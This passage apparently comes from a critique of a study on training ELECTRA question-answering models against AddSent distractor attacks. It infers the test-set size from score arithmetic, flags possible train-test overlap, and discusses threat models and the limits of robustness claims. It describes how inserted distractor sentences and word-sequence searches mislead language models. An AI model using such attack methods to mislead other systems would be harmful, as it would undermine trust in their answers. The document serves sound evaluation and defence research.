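Another example shows why human checks matter. The question is when the Eiffel Tower was built, the passage gives 1889, and the AddSent-style distractor says that Gustave Eiffel built it in 1887. The distractor contradicts the correct answer, so the example isn't valid by Jia and Liang's standard. The example may be only an illustration, but Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh list manual checks among their evaluations and report no results from them.

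#### How they divided the data

Jia and Liang built AddSent from 1,000 questions in SQuAD's development set. The version on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, *squad adversarial*, has 3,560 rows, which include unaltered questions and up to five attacked versions of each question. It comes only as a validation set, so anyone who wants to train on these examples has to divide them into training and test sets first.

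Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh don't describe how they did this. One of their error tables covers all 3,560 rows, but they also say they trained on 1,779 AddSent examples. Their scores give some evidence of the test set's size, because each score must equal a whole number of correct answers divided by that size. All fourteen AddSent scores for models trained on attacked examples fit a test set of 1,780 rows, exactly half the file. For example, 88.43% is 1,574 out of 1,780. Any single score would fit by chance about 18% of the time, so fourteen matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The undefended ELECTRA-base's score of 68.90% fits 3,560 rows but not 1,780.

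The most likely explanation is that the researchers trained on one half of the file, tested the trained models on the other half, and tested the undefended ELECTRA-base on all of it. If so, no row was in both the training and test data, but the same question could have been. If each of the 1,000 questions appears once unaltered and the other 2,560 rows are attacked versions, dividing the rows at random would leave roughly four in five test rows with another version of the same question, and the same correct answer, in the training half. Keeping all versions of a question in the same half would avoid this. The paper doesn't state how the researchers divided the file, and its public record lists only one version, dated 6 January 2026, and no code from them.

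A separate doubt is that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh may have trained on SQuAD's development set, because they report 10,570 SQuAD examples in their ordinary training data and that set is the same size. The match doesn't prove it, and elsewhere they give 10,570 as the size of the whole mixture.

Their other results are mixed evidence on whether they trained on the test questions. ELECTRA-base's ordinary score rose by 4.5 points, even though they say they started from the released pre-trained model, which would mean that it learned from about an eighth as many ordinary questions as the undefended version. Training on the test questions would explain this rise. But with the 80–20 mixture of ordinary and AddSent examples, ELECTRA-small's ordinary score fell from 78.16 to 62.85, which is hard to reconcile with training on the test questions. Neither the paper nor any released code shows that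 the training and test data overlapped.

A control model trained on the same 10,570 examples without distractors would help. If its ordinary score also rose to about 90, the distractors could not be the cause of the rise. It would be better still to avoid the problem by making the attacked examples from SQuAD's training set, as Jia and Liang did in 2017.

Even if the division was clean, the drop after adding variety, 41 rows out of 1,780, is close to the limit of what the test could detect. If the rows are treated as independent and the models as separate samples, the difference is 2.3 points, plus or minus 2.2. Pairing the models' answers would narrow that interval, while allowing for related rows would widen it. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh acknowledge that limited computing power restricted the number of training runs per configuration.

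### General robustness and stated families of attacks

Even with this design, no finite set of attacks can prove a model robust. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because it requires that no attack succeeds, and a test can only show that some attacks failed. For example, a thousand common words can form 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, and AddAny tries only thousands of them.

Random testing is especially weak evidence that a system can withstand a determined attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails in one of every billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker would search for one deliberately.

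Researchers usually limit their claim to a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The defence then has to work only within those limits. For instance, they might claim that the defended model loses no more than five points when an attacker adds one grammatical sentence anywhere in an English news or encyclopedia passage, leaves the answer valid and makes at most 1,000 queries. Finding a more damaging attack within these limits would refute the claim. An attack that adds two sentences falls outside them, though it might still show that the claim has little practical value.

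If the family is small enough, the researchers can test all of it. Five approved distractors and six possible positions give 30 attacked passages for each question. A model that answers all 30 correctly is certain to withstand that attack on that question. This guarantee, like the formal proofs of robustness that Carlini and colleagues discuss, covers only the examples tested. Conclusions about new questions still depend on sampling.

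This reply answers the logical objection but not a practical one. People who use these models care about inserted text that nobody has anticipated, and a claim about one family gives them little information about that. Leaving one family out of training at a time gives some evidence, since success on four unfamiliar families is a reason to expect success on a fifth. But researchers choose families they know how to build, which are not a random sample of the attacks a model might meet, so a confidence interval cannot show how far to extend that expectation to other attacks.
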